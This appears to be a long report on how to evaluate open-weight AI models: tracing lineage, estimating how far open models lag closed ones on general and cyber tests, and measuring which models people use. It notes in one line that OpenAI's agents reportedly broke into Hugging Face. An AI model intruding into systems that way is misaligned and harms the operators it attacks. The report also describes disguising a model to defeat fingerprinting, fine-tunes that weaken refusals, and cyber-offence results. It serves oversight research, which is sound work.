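When a model is available only through a hosting company, an evaluator has to work from its answers. PhyloLM, a method that Bin Adil and Aamir cite, builds family trees of models from their outputs alone. Outputs are weaker evidence of descent, because two unrelated models may give similar answers if they learned from similar data.

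### How modelDNA identifies a base model

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA is a free tool that combines several of these comparisons. It works in five steps:

1. It reads the header of the weights file, which lists the name, shape and location of every matrix.
2. It downloads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that is one weight in 32. A formula based on the matrix's role and layer fixes the positions, so models of the same shape always supply the same positions.
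3. It calculates four signals: the curve of variation across layers, the values of certain small vectors, the sampled weights themselves, and each matrix's largest singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.
4. It compares these signals with stored results for 37 base models and converts the similarities into a probability of descent from each.
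5. It names a parent if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports only that the model may belong to the same family.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the tool downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes. The check takes about two minutes and needs no specialised chip.

In the main test, modelDNA identified the correct parent for all 13 models from a list of eight candidates. It gave no false match in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. It assigned probabilities of at most 0.66 to wrong parents and at least 0.94 to correct ones.

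This result is promising, but it comes from a small test by the tool's own designers. If the comparisons were independent, 107 without an error would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a false-match rate of up to 2.8 per cent, and 13 successes out of 13 with a detection rate as low as 79 per cent.

Bin Adil and Aamir chose the 0.90 threshold because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make. When one of the four signals is unavailable, the calculation substitutes the average for unrelated models, so missing data can't create a match. As a result, the tool misses some true links. For example, it placed AlphaMonarch-7B, a merge whose ancestors all descend from Mistral, in the right family but could not confirm its parentage.

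That caution is appropriate in a public dispute about copying, where a mistake can damage someone's reputation. An evaluator who is only sorting models into groups for sampling can accept weaker evidence, because putting a model in the wrong group just makes the estimate a little less precise.

A tool can identify a model's parent correctly but get the type of modification wrong. The tool labelled Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune of Llama 2, as a quantized copy because training had changed its weights so little. An evaluator who trusted the label might skip testing the model's refusals, which even light fine-tuning can weaken.

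Casper and colleagues judged that tracing every model on a platform was intractable with the methods they reviewed, which would need millions of pairwise comparisons. Comparing each model only with a fixed list of base models takes much less work. At two minutes per repository, one computer could check 2.96 million repositories in about 11 years, and a hundred computers could do it in about six weeks. Four computers could keep up with the 2,500 new uploads a day. But this would identify only each model's distant ancestor, and only if the ancestor is on the list and the file is in a format the tool can read.

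### Reading the recipe of a merge

The same samples can reveal the proportions in a merge. Take the earlier merge of a medical and a programming fine-tune, and suppose its maker had kept the proportions secret. The evaluator subtracts the base from all three models:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical changes | +0.20 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Programming changes | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
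| Changes in the merge | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

Only the programming model changed the second weight, so its share must be 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. That accounts for 0.05 of the change in the first weight and leaves 0.10 for the medical model, whose share is therefore 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. These shares also give the correct change in the third weight: 0.5 × (−0.30) + 0.5 × 0.20 = −0.05.

A real merge has billions of weights and may not fit any proportions exactly, so modelDNA finds the proportions with the smallest total error. It must subtract the base, because otherwise the parents look almost identical and the calculation can't separate their contributions.

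Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method on Monarch-7B, a DARE-TIES merge whose maker had published the recipe:

| | First parent | Second parent | Third parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published proportion | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Recovered proportion | 0.371 | 0.347 | 0.291 |

Even so, the tool classed the case as ambiguous. It labels a model a merge only if combining the parents removes at least 30 per cent of the error left by the best single parent. An ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25 per cent by chance when the evaluator adds an irrelevant second parent. Monarch-7B reached only 22 per cent, partly because DARE discards changes at random.

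The evaluator must also supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out AlphaMonarch-7B's true parent and included its grandparents, the calculation gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. An evaluator could easily mistake that sign of distant ancestry for a direct parent's share.

### What tracing misses

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, and the resulting weights don't show where those answers came from. DeepSeek, for example, trained Qwen models on R1's outputs. Comparing weights would link these models to Qwen but not to R1, the source of much of their reasoning. An evaluator who grouped models only by weights would put them with other Qwen fine-tunes, which may behave quite differently.

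Someone can also disguise a model deliberately by rearranging the network's units, which defeats three of modelDNA's four signals without changing the model's answers. The fourth signal, the singular values, stays the same, so a model that matches a base only on these should arouse suspicion. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim to catch someone with enough computing power to retrain the model extensively, and they cite attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had thought robust.

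Shang and colleagues propose a method for tracing a model's parent that is meant to work even after pruning and repeated fine-tuning. It checks whether the suspect model, its supposed parent and the difference between their weights respond consistently to a set of probes. They report that it held up against a range of deliberate attacks. However, it uses the parent's initial weights, which may be available only to the owner, and assumes legal access to the suspect model's file. The method would therefore suit a court case better than a survey of millions of models.

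Changes to a model's structure cause simpler failures. For example, modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers, 16 more than its parent. Weights also can't be compared without a file, so private versions such as the clinic's can't be traced this way.

### How durable are watermarks?

Developers could make their models easier to trace by adding a hidden identifying mark, called a watermark, before release. Anyone running a model locally can switch off software that marks its output, so a lasting watermark has to be in the weights. It can be either a faint pattern in the numbers or an unusual response to a secret prompt.

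Casper and colleagues cite tests in which quantization, fine-tuning, merging and pruning could each make current watermarks in a model's output undetectable. Some marks in the weights are much harder to remove but remain vulnerable to distillation or combined modifications. There is no standard test for such combinations, although people commonly quantize fine-tuned models.

A watermark would add little when an evaluator already has the weights file, since the evaluator can identify the base model quite well from ordinary weights. It would be most useful for recognising a model from its answers, but it would work only if the developer had added it before release. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or any other tracing method in the documentation of the ten popular language-model families they reviewed.

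### Using lineage to choose a sample

Lineage lets an evaluator divide models into groups by base model, type of change and size, then test some from each group. This is called stratified sampling. The estimate for the whole population weights each group's result by its size:

overall share = Σ (models in group / all models) × share found in group

The second column below comes from Wei and colleagues' count of declared derivatives, ignoring some overlap between the groups. The test results are invented.

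| Type of change | Models | Tested | Weakened refusals | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 243,502 | 250 | 50 (20%) | 48,700 |
| Adapter | 270,177 | 250 | 30 (12%) | 32,400 |
| Quantized | 124,908 | 250 | 5 (2%) | 2,500 |
| Merge | 14,455 | 250 | 75 (30%) | 4,300 |
| All | 653,042 | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 88,000 (13.5%) |

The unweighted figure of 16 per cent is too high because merges make up a quarter of the sample but only 2 per cent of the population. The weighted estimate of 13.5 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A purely random sample of 1,000 would have given a similar overall estimate but included only about 22 merges, too few to say much about them.

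At the prices estimated earlier, 1,000 agent evaluations would cost about $400,000. Expert red-teaming of the same models would cost $8 million and occupy 44 people for a year. A government or a large developer could do either.

The number of tests per group falls quickly as the groups get finer. Ten base models, four types of change and three sizes make 120 groups, which leaves about eight tests for each. Grouping also helps less if the models in a group differ widely, as the fine-tunes of a single base did in Kahana and colleagues' tests.

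An evaluator can include models without a declared parent by drawing a random sample from all repositories and tracing only the models in the sample. Tracing 1,000 models would take one computer about 33 hours. Leaving out models without a declared parent would bias the estimate if people who don't document their models also take less care over safety.

### What a clean sample can rule out

A sample can measure a common problem well but is much weaker evidence that a rare one is absent. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 randomly chosen repositories and finds nothing dangerous. If a share p of all repositories were dangerous, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest share compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

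p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The limit is 0.3 per cent, or about 8,900 of 2.96 million repositories, if the test is perfect. If the test catches only 90 per cent of dangerous models, the limit rises to about 9,900.

Larger samples lower the limit roughly in proportion. Testing 10,000 repositories would reduce it to about 890, and testing 100,000 to about 90. If the platform held only one dangerous model, the evaluator would have to test 95 per cent of the repositories, or 2.8 million, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Even one may matter, since anyone can download it.

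Evaluators can do better by sampling from groups that seem more likely to contain dangerous models. About 14,800 scientific models were released in 2026. If evaluators tested a random sample of 1,000 and found none dangerous, they could estimate that at most about 44 of the whole group were dangerous. That estimate would not apply to other groups.

### Is it enough to test the popular models?

The best objection to the claim that evaluation is infeasible is that most of those 2.96 million repositories don't matter because hardly anyone uses them. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, states that 1.5 per cent of repositories receive 99.2 per cent of downloads. The analyst firm theCUBE Research gives the same numbers.

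All the sources show that downloads are heavily concentrated in a small fraction of models, but the exact shares are uncertain. According to The AI Wire, 85.6 per cent of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with at least 200. Longpre and colleagues, who used Hugging Face's internal logs, counted 851,000 above that threshold a year earlier. Lifetime totals don't fall, so the two sources probably count differently. Kahana and colleagues report that 0.0015 per cent of models receive 95 per cent of downloads. That would be about 30 models out of two million, which is hard to reconcile with Longpre and colleagues' finding that 2,875 leading models received only half of all downloads.

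If the 1.5 per cent figure is right, the popular group contains about 44,000 repositories. A short benchmark of each would cost about $133,000 in total, and an agent evaluation about $18 million. Tracing lineage would reduce these costs further, because many popular repositories are conversions of the same few models. Expert red-teaming would still take almost 2,000 people a year. The objection is largely right about problems that harm ordinary users, such as a popular fine-tune with weakened refusals, and automated tests of the popular models would be worth the cost.

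The case for starting with the most downloaded models is less convincing for serious misuse, partly because downloads are a poor measure of use. Longpre and colleagues point out that vLLM's automated testing repeatedly downloads OPT-125M, an old model that few people run. The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into numbers for search. No model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of the 25 date from 2022. An evaluator who started at the top of this list would spend the first weeks on small, old models that pose little danger.

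Longpre and colleagues reduce this distortion by counting only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. No adjustment can account for use elsewhere, such as on a hosting company's servers. Hugging Face warns in its own report that activity on its platform doesn't measure private deployments.

The less popular models also have many downloads in total. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone has 1.55 billion downloads, so the remaining 0.8 per cent of all downloads must be at least 12 million. One capable user could cause serious harm with a dangerous version, and someone planning this has good reason to look beyond the popular models.

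### Finding the strongest unpopular versions

Kahana and colleagues found that rarely downloaded versions can be the most capable in their families. They called a model a "hidden gem" if it was outside the top 1 per cent by downloads, inside the top 1 per cent by score, and better than every popular model. All four families they tested contained hidden gems. In the Qwen2.5-3B family, two official versions accounted for more than 80 per cent of downloads, but a fine-tune outside the popular group scored 5.5 points higher in mathematics. The 96 per cent mathematics score in the Llama family also came from a rarely downloaded model.

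An evaluator can't find the strongest versions from their place in the family tree, because they did not cluster near the original or follow any obvious path. Stratified sampling would usually miss them too, since it measures what is typical of a group. Finding the strongest one requires testing every member of the family, at least briefly.

Kahana and colleagues showed that testing in stages can find one of the best models in a family with few questions per model. Their method keeps only the 100 models in each family that score best in the first round. They ran it 100 times on each family, with an average of 50 questions per model. The models it chose had an average rank between 1.6 and 3.6, where 1 is the best in the family. Dividing the same number of questions equally among all the models gave average ranks between 17 and 115.

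Asking each of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives 50 questions would produce about 7.6 million answers. If a chip can produce 2,500 short answers an hour, this would take roughly 3,000 chip-hours, or $9,000, plus considerable time to download and load each model. Larger models would cost more, and searching for a dangerous ability would require questions about it. Even at several times the cost, an evaluator could afford to look for the most capable public derivatives in a chosen subject, including those that almost nobody has downloaded.

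## How can the abilities of open models as a group be tracked?

Researchers can track open models as a group by measuring how far they trail the best closed models. Most estimates from 2026 put the strongest open-weight models 3 to 8 months behind. Models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card or a good laptop seem to be about a year behind. Researchers don't have comparably good figures on which models people use.

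The strongest open model, the strongest one that fits on a laptop and the one most people run are usually different models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to 4.5 bits per weight, it would take up about 1,600 gigabytes and need 50 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Strong models also aren't necessarily popular. Models from newer developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai tended to look like a "rounding error" in the adoption data for 2025, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

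### How researchers calculate the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures how far open-weight models lag behind the world's best model. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the last date on which the world's best model was no better. The lag for that day is the number of days since that date, and Epoch averages these lags over the whole period.

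On 20 April 2026, for example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, which Google released on 18 November 2025. The best closed model before that, GPT-5, scores 150.0. Taken at face value, these scores put Kimi K2.6 five months behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, so it would have passed six months by late May if none had followed. An average over a few months therefore depends a good deal on when developers release their models.

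Epoch also allows for measurement error by resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it beats it in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. By this rule, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. If Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average would be six months.

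Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The lag may have grown slightly since then, but the newer figure is already out of date. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared after May, and by November the newer closed models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Converting months to points

Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a lag of four months should correspond to a gap of 14 × 4/12 = 4.7 points. But when Epoch compared the best open and closed scores on each day, the average gap was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

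Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the rule for catching up. An open model can meet it by winning 5 per cent of the recalculations while still a few points behind, which shortens the lag without changing the gap in points. The stricter rule gives a lag of six months, which converts to 7 points and is within the confidence interval. Subtracting about 8 points from the best closed model's score therefore gives a better estimate of the best open model's score than subtracting 5.

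### Why one model can have several lags

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how much the estimate depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another index of general ability to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as GLM-5.2, then counts the months between the two releases.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber abilities with 70 short tasks and a group of simulated networks. Each task tested a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application, while each network had to be attacked from start to finish. The attack on the main network had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models 4–7 months behind the frontier overall, down from 6–10 months for those released between January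 and September 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested both general and cyber abilities. These are the closed models that each method found comparable to GLM-5.2, including those in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Measure | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
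| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two government institutes used different cyber tests but identified the same closed model as the match, so the four-month figure is fairly solid for short cyber tasks. Results on longer attacks are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

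AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but those tokens cost much less with some models than with others. A full run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help with steps the model sometimes completes, but not with steps it can never complete.

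A lag also measures only how long open models took to reach an earlier level, and they may take more or less time to match today's closed models. AISI observed unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it doesn't claim that open models will match them within the same four to seven months.

Later results suggest that open models may take longer to catch up. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this isn't firm evidence that the gap has widened. In September, Epoch also found a lag of about seven months in a very different skill, reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

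### How close did Kimi K3 come?

The reception of Kimi K3 shows how a single ranking can mislead. In July 2026, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The lag had disappeared by that measure, which came from Arena, a service where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

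A week later, a joint government evaluation found Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

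On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best closed models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the evaluators can't say how reliable the model is. The success does show that the best open-weight model could already occasionally take over a small and poorly defended network, though the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

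Both results can be right, because people's preferences between two web pages are very weak evidence of a model's ability to attack a network. The lag on cyber tasks is the relevant one for planning cyber defences, and a cautious planner would use the shortest credible estimate. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

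### Do public benchmarks understate the gap?

The main evidence that they do comes from CAISI, which evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In DeepSeek's own results, the model performed about as well as models released two months earlier, but in CAISI's it performed only as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick those on which DeepSeek did badly.

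CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, choosing the values that best explain which models solved which tasks:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93 per cent chance.

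The gap was much larger on some tests than on others:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public, programming) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private, abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public, hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

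The two programming tests give the clearest comparison. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on PortBench, which no developer could have trained on. GLM-5.2 later trailed by 6 points on the public test and 36 on PortBench. A plausible explanation from Epoch is that developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks.

Training for the test can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek was 39 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is also public. Some public benchmarks are too easy to show a difference between strong models. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, for example, both scored at least 95 per cent on CAISI's three mathematics tests. PortBench also tests a different kind of work from SWE-Bench Verified, since it involves rewriting a whole program in another language instead of fixing a reported fault.

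The gap may also be larger than these tests show because closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, as Epoch notes. Other factors make open models look worse than they are. AISI made no special effort to bring out their full ability, and CAISI found that leaving out a prompt recommended by Z.ai lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 per cent. A faulty host could also lower a model's scores, but CAISI avoided this by running the weights itself and reproducing some of the developers' results.

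CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones, but the two comparisons are nearly the same while the best open models are Chinese. CAISI is also part of a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival, though its agreement with AISI about GLM-5.2's cyber ability is some reassurance. There is a good case that popular public benchmarks understate the gap, and it is reasonable to add two or three months for general ability. The evidence doesn't support adding anything for short cyber tasks.

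All these estimates are for models as their developers released them. CAISI left the models' built-in refusals in place, and neither institute reports fine-tuning the models before testing. A determined user may be able to get more capability out of the weights, so the lag for that user could be shorter than estimated.

### What fits on a graphics card or a laptop?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card, an Nvidia RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. One such model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B from July 2025, scored 53 on an index of general ability by the company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier, scored 52, though it still ranked above the Qwen model in Arena's ranking. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so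 the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

Epoch doesn't appear to have repeated this study, but its index allows a rough update. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released 11 months earlier, scored 144.6. The small model's score has an uncertainty interval of 141.0 to 151.4. The lower end falls between o1-mini and o1, both from late 2024, and the upper end is a little above GPT-5, so the lag could be anywhere from about 7 to 17 months.

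At 4.5 bits per weight, a model of this size takes about 20 gigabytes, so it fits on a 32-gigabyte card or in the memory of a well-equipped laptop. It is fairly fast because it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory would need a smaller model or much heavier quantization.

Ahmad Osman expects slower progress. He forecast that a 32-gigabyte card would be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, or by late 2027, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of his talk. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model from December 2025, so a gaming card would be able to run a model of similar capability about two years after the closed one came out. Osman called his forecast conservative.

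### What could a laptop user run a year after a closed release?

Suppose small models keep improving at the same 14 points a year as the best closed ones. If a laptop model takes L months to match a closed one, then twelve months after the closed model's release, the difference between the laptop model's score and the closed model's is:

difference = 14 × (12 − L) / 12

L starts from the 11 months measured for Qwen 3.5 Flash. But a laptop would run a 4-bit version, which usually loses a point or two on short reasoning tests, and public benchmarks may overstate small models' abilities. The allowances below for these two effects are based on judgement rather than measurement. The middle allowance for public benchmarks, 3 months, is roughly the difference between GLM-5.2's lag on the general index and its lag in CAISI's general tests. The highest, 6 months, is the difference between DeepSeek's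 and CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured lag | 11 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| Allowance for quantization | 0 | 1 month | 2 months |
| Allowance for public benchmarks | 0 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Total (L) | 11 months | 15 months | 19 months |
| Difference after a year | +1.2 points | −3.5 points | −8.2 points |

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 158.2. By this estimate, a laptop user in April 2027 could run a model that performs like one scoring about 155, with a plausible range from 150 to 159. That model would probably be slightly weaker than GPT-5.5 but close to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best closed models of February 2026. The low end of the range, 150, is the level of GPT-5.

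The weakest assumption is that a 35-billion-parameter model can keep improving at this rate. Reasoning seems to compress well into small models, but a small model can't hold as many facts as a large one. If progress in small models slowed to 10 points a year while L was still based on the old rate, the estimate would be too high.

A laptop user also has much less computing power than an evaluator. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short cyber task and 100 million for each run on a network. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a laptop would take about 14 hours to reach the smaller limit and 23 days to reach the larger one. The laptop could match the closed model's score on short questions long before it could do the same volume of work.

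### Which models do people use?

Downloads are the most complete public record, though an imperfect measure of use. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice the combined total of the next eight major developers. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of downloads among the mainline open language models they track. This suggests that the typical downloaded model is much weaker than the best open one. But automated software tests tend to download small models, so the typical model in use may be larger than the typical download.

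Lambert and Brand partly correct for this by comparing each model's downloads with a target for models of similar size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had roughly 17 to 20 times its target, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs.

The number of new derivatives, such as fine-tunes, shows which models people find worth adapting. Qwen's share reached 69 per cent in February 2026. To avoid counting repackaged files as new work, Lambert and Brand leave out formats made for local use, such as GGUF. That is reasonable for measuring adaptation, but it excludes the files that laptop users are most likely to run.

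Hosting marketplaces give a more direct measure of use. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, counts the tokens that each model processes. In its data, Chinese models' share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8 to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek led with 31.1 per cent and Xiaomi followed with 27.2, although Qwen had far more downloads than either. Meta's share fell from 37.4 per cent to zero, yet its Llama models were still the base for 11 per cent of new derivatives in February. Lambert and Brand say that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. This holds for the rise of Chinese models, but much less well for individual developers.

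OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most used open models each month, so Meta's zero just means that none of its models made the list. The figures also measure tokens rather than people, so one automated agent that uses 100 million tokens counts as much as 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. They leave out customers who deal directly with a host, and all use on private servers and laptops.

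A widely used product may hardly appear in any of these counts. According to Interconnects, the coding company Cursor built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese open model. Cursor's customers may add nothing to the original model's downloads or to OpenRouter's traffic.

### Surveys, incidents and internet scans

Surveys could reach private users who don't appear in any public log. A researcher could ask hospitals, for example, which models they run and whether they have modified them. But respondents may know only a product's name, not which model it uses, and someone who uses a model for crime has good reason to lie or not reply. Because a survey samples only some users, it would also probably miss a version that only a few companies used.

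Incident reports would be the most direct evidence of harm, but they depend on someone recognising the model involved. A developer can look for misuse of a model it hosts but, as Tse and colleagues point out, not of one whose weights it has released. If a list has more incidents for closed models, that might therefore be only because their developers can find misuse more easily.

Known cases also tend to be those that somebody chose to publicise. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. An attacker who used the same model would have no reason to announce it. In Epoch's October test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, which shows what attackers could afford but not whether any have used the model this way. An attack program usually has no reliable sign of which model wrote it.

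Internet scans can find some of the computers that run models locally. Many local inference programs include a server that accepts requests from other software. If the owner leaves it open to the internet, a scanner can connect to it and often get a list of the installed models. This could reveal private use that doesn't appear in download counts or marketplace data, including use of repackaged and modified versions.

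A scan counts only exposed machines, though, and nobody knows what share of all local machines are exposed. If a scan found 10,000 servers, the total would be 1 million with one machine in 100 exposed, or 10 million with one in 1,000. The scan would miss careful owners, including careful criminals. The list also gives only file names, which an owner can change, and an installed model may be unused.

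Offline laptops don't appear in scans or marketplace traffic, so estimates of which models a laptop could run are more useful to evaluators than any count of the models laptops are running.

### What group measures leave out

None of these measures shows who has which version. The best open model would have the same ECI score and lag whether ten people or ten million had a copy without safeguards. Even perfect download and traffic figures for a model family wouldn't show that a particular laboratory had fine-tuned one of the models on virology papers.

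A rare specialised derivative may not affect the group's score at all. Epoch gives a model a score only if enough public benchmark results exist for it, which excludes nearly all fine-tunes. Even if Epoch did include one, its speciality could have little effect on its score. In a simple average of 20 benchmarks, a gain of 40 points on one raises the overall score by only 2 points, less than the usual uncertainty in a model's ECI score. A dangerous speciality that no public benchmark covers wouldn't raise the score at all.
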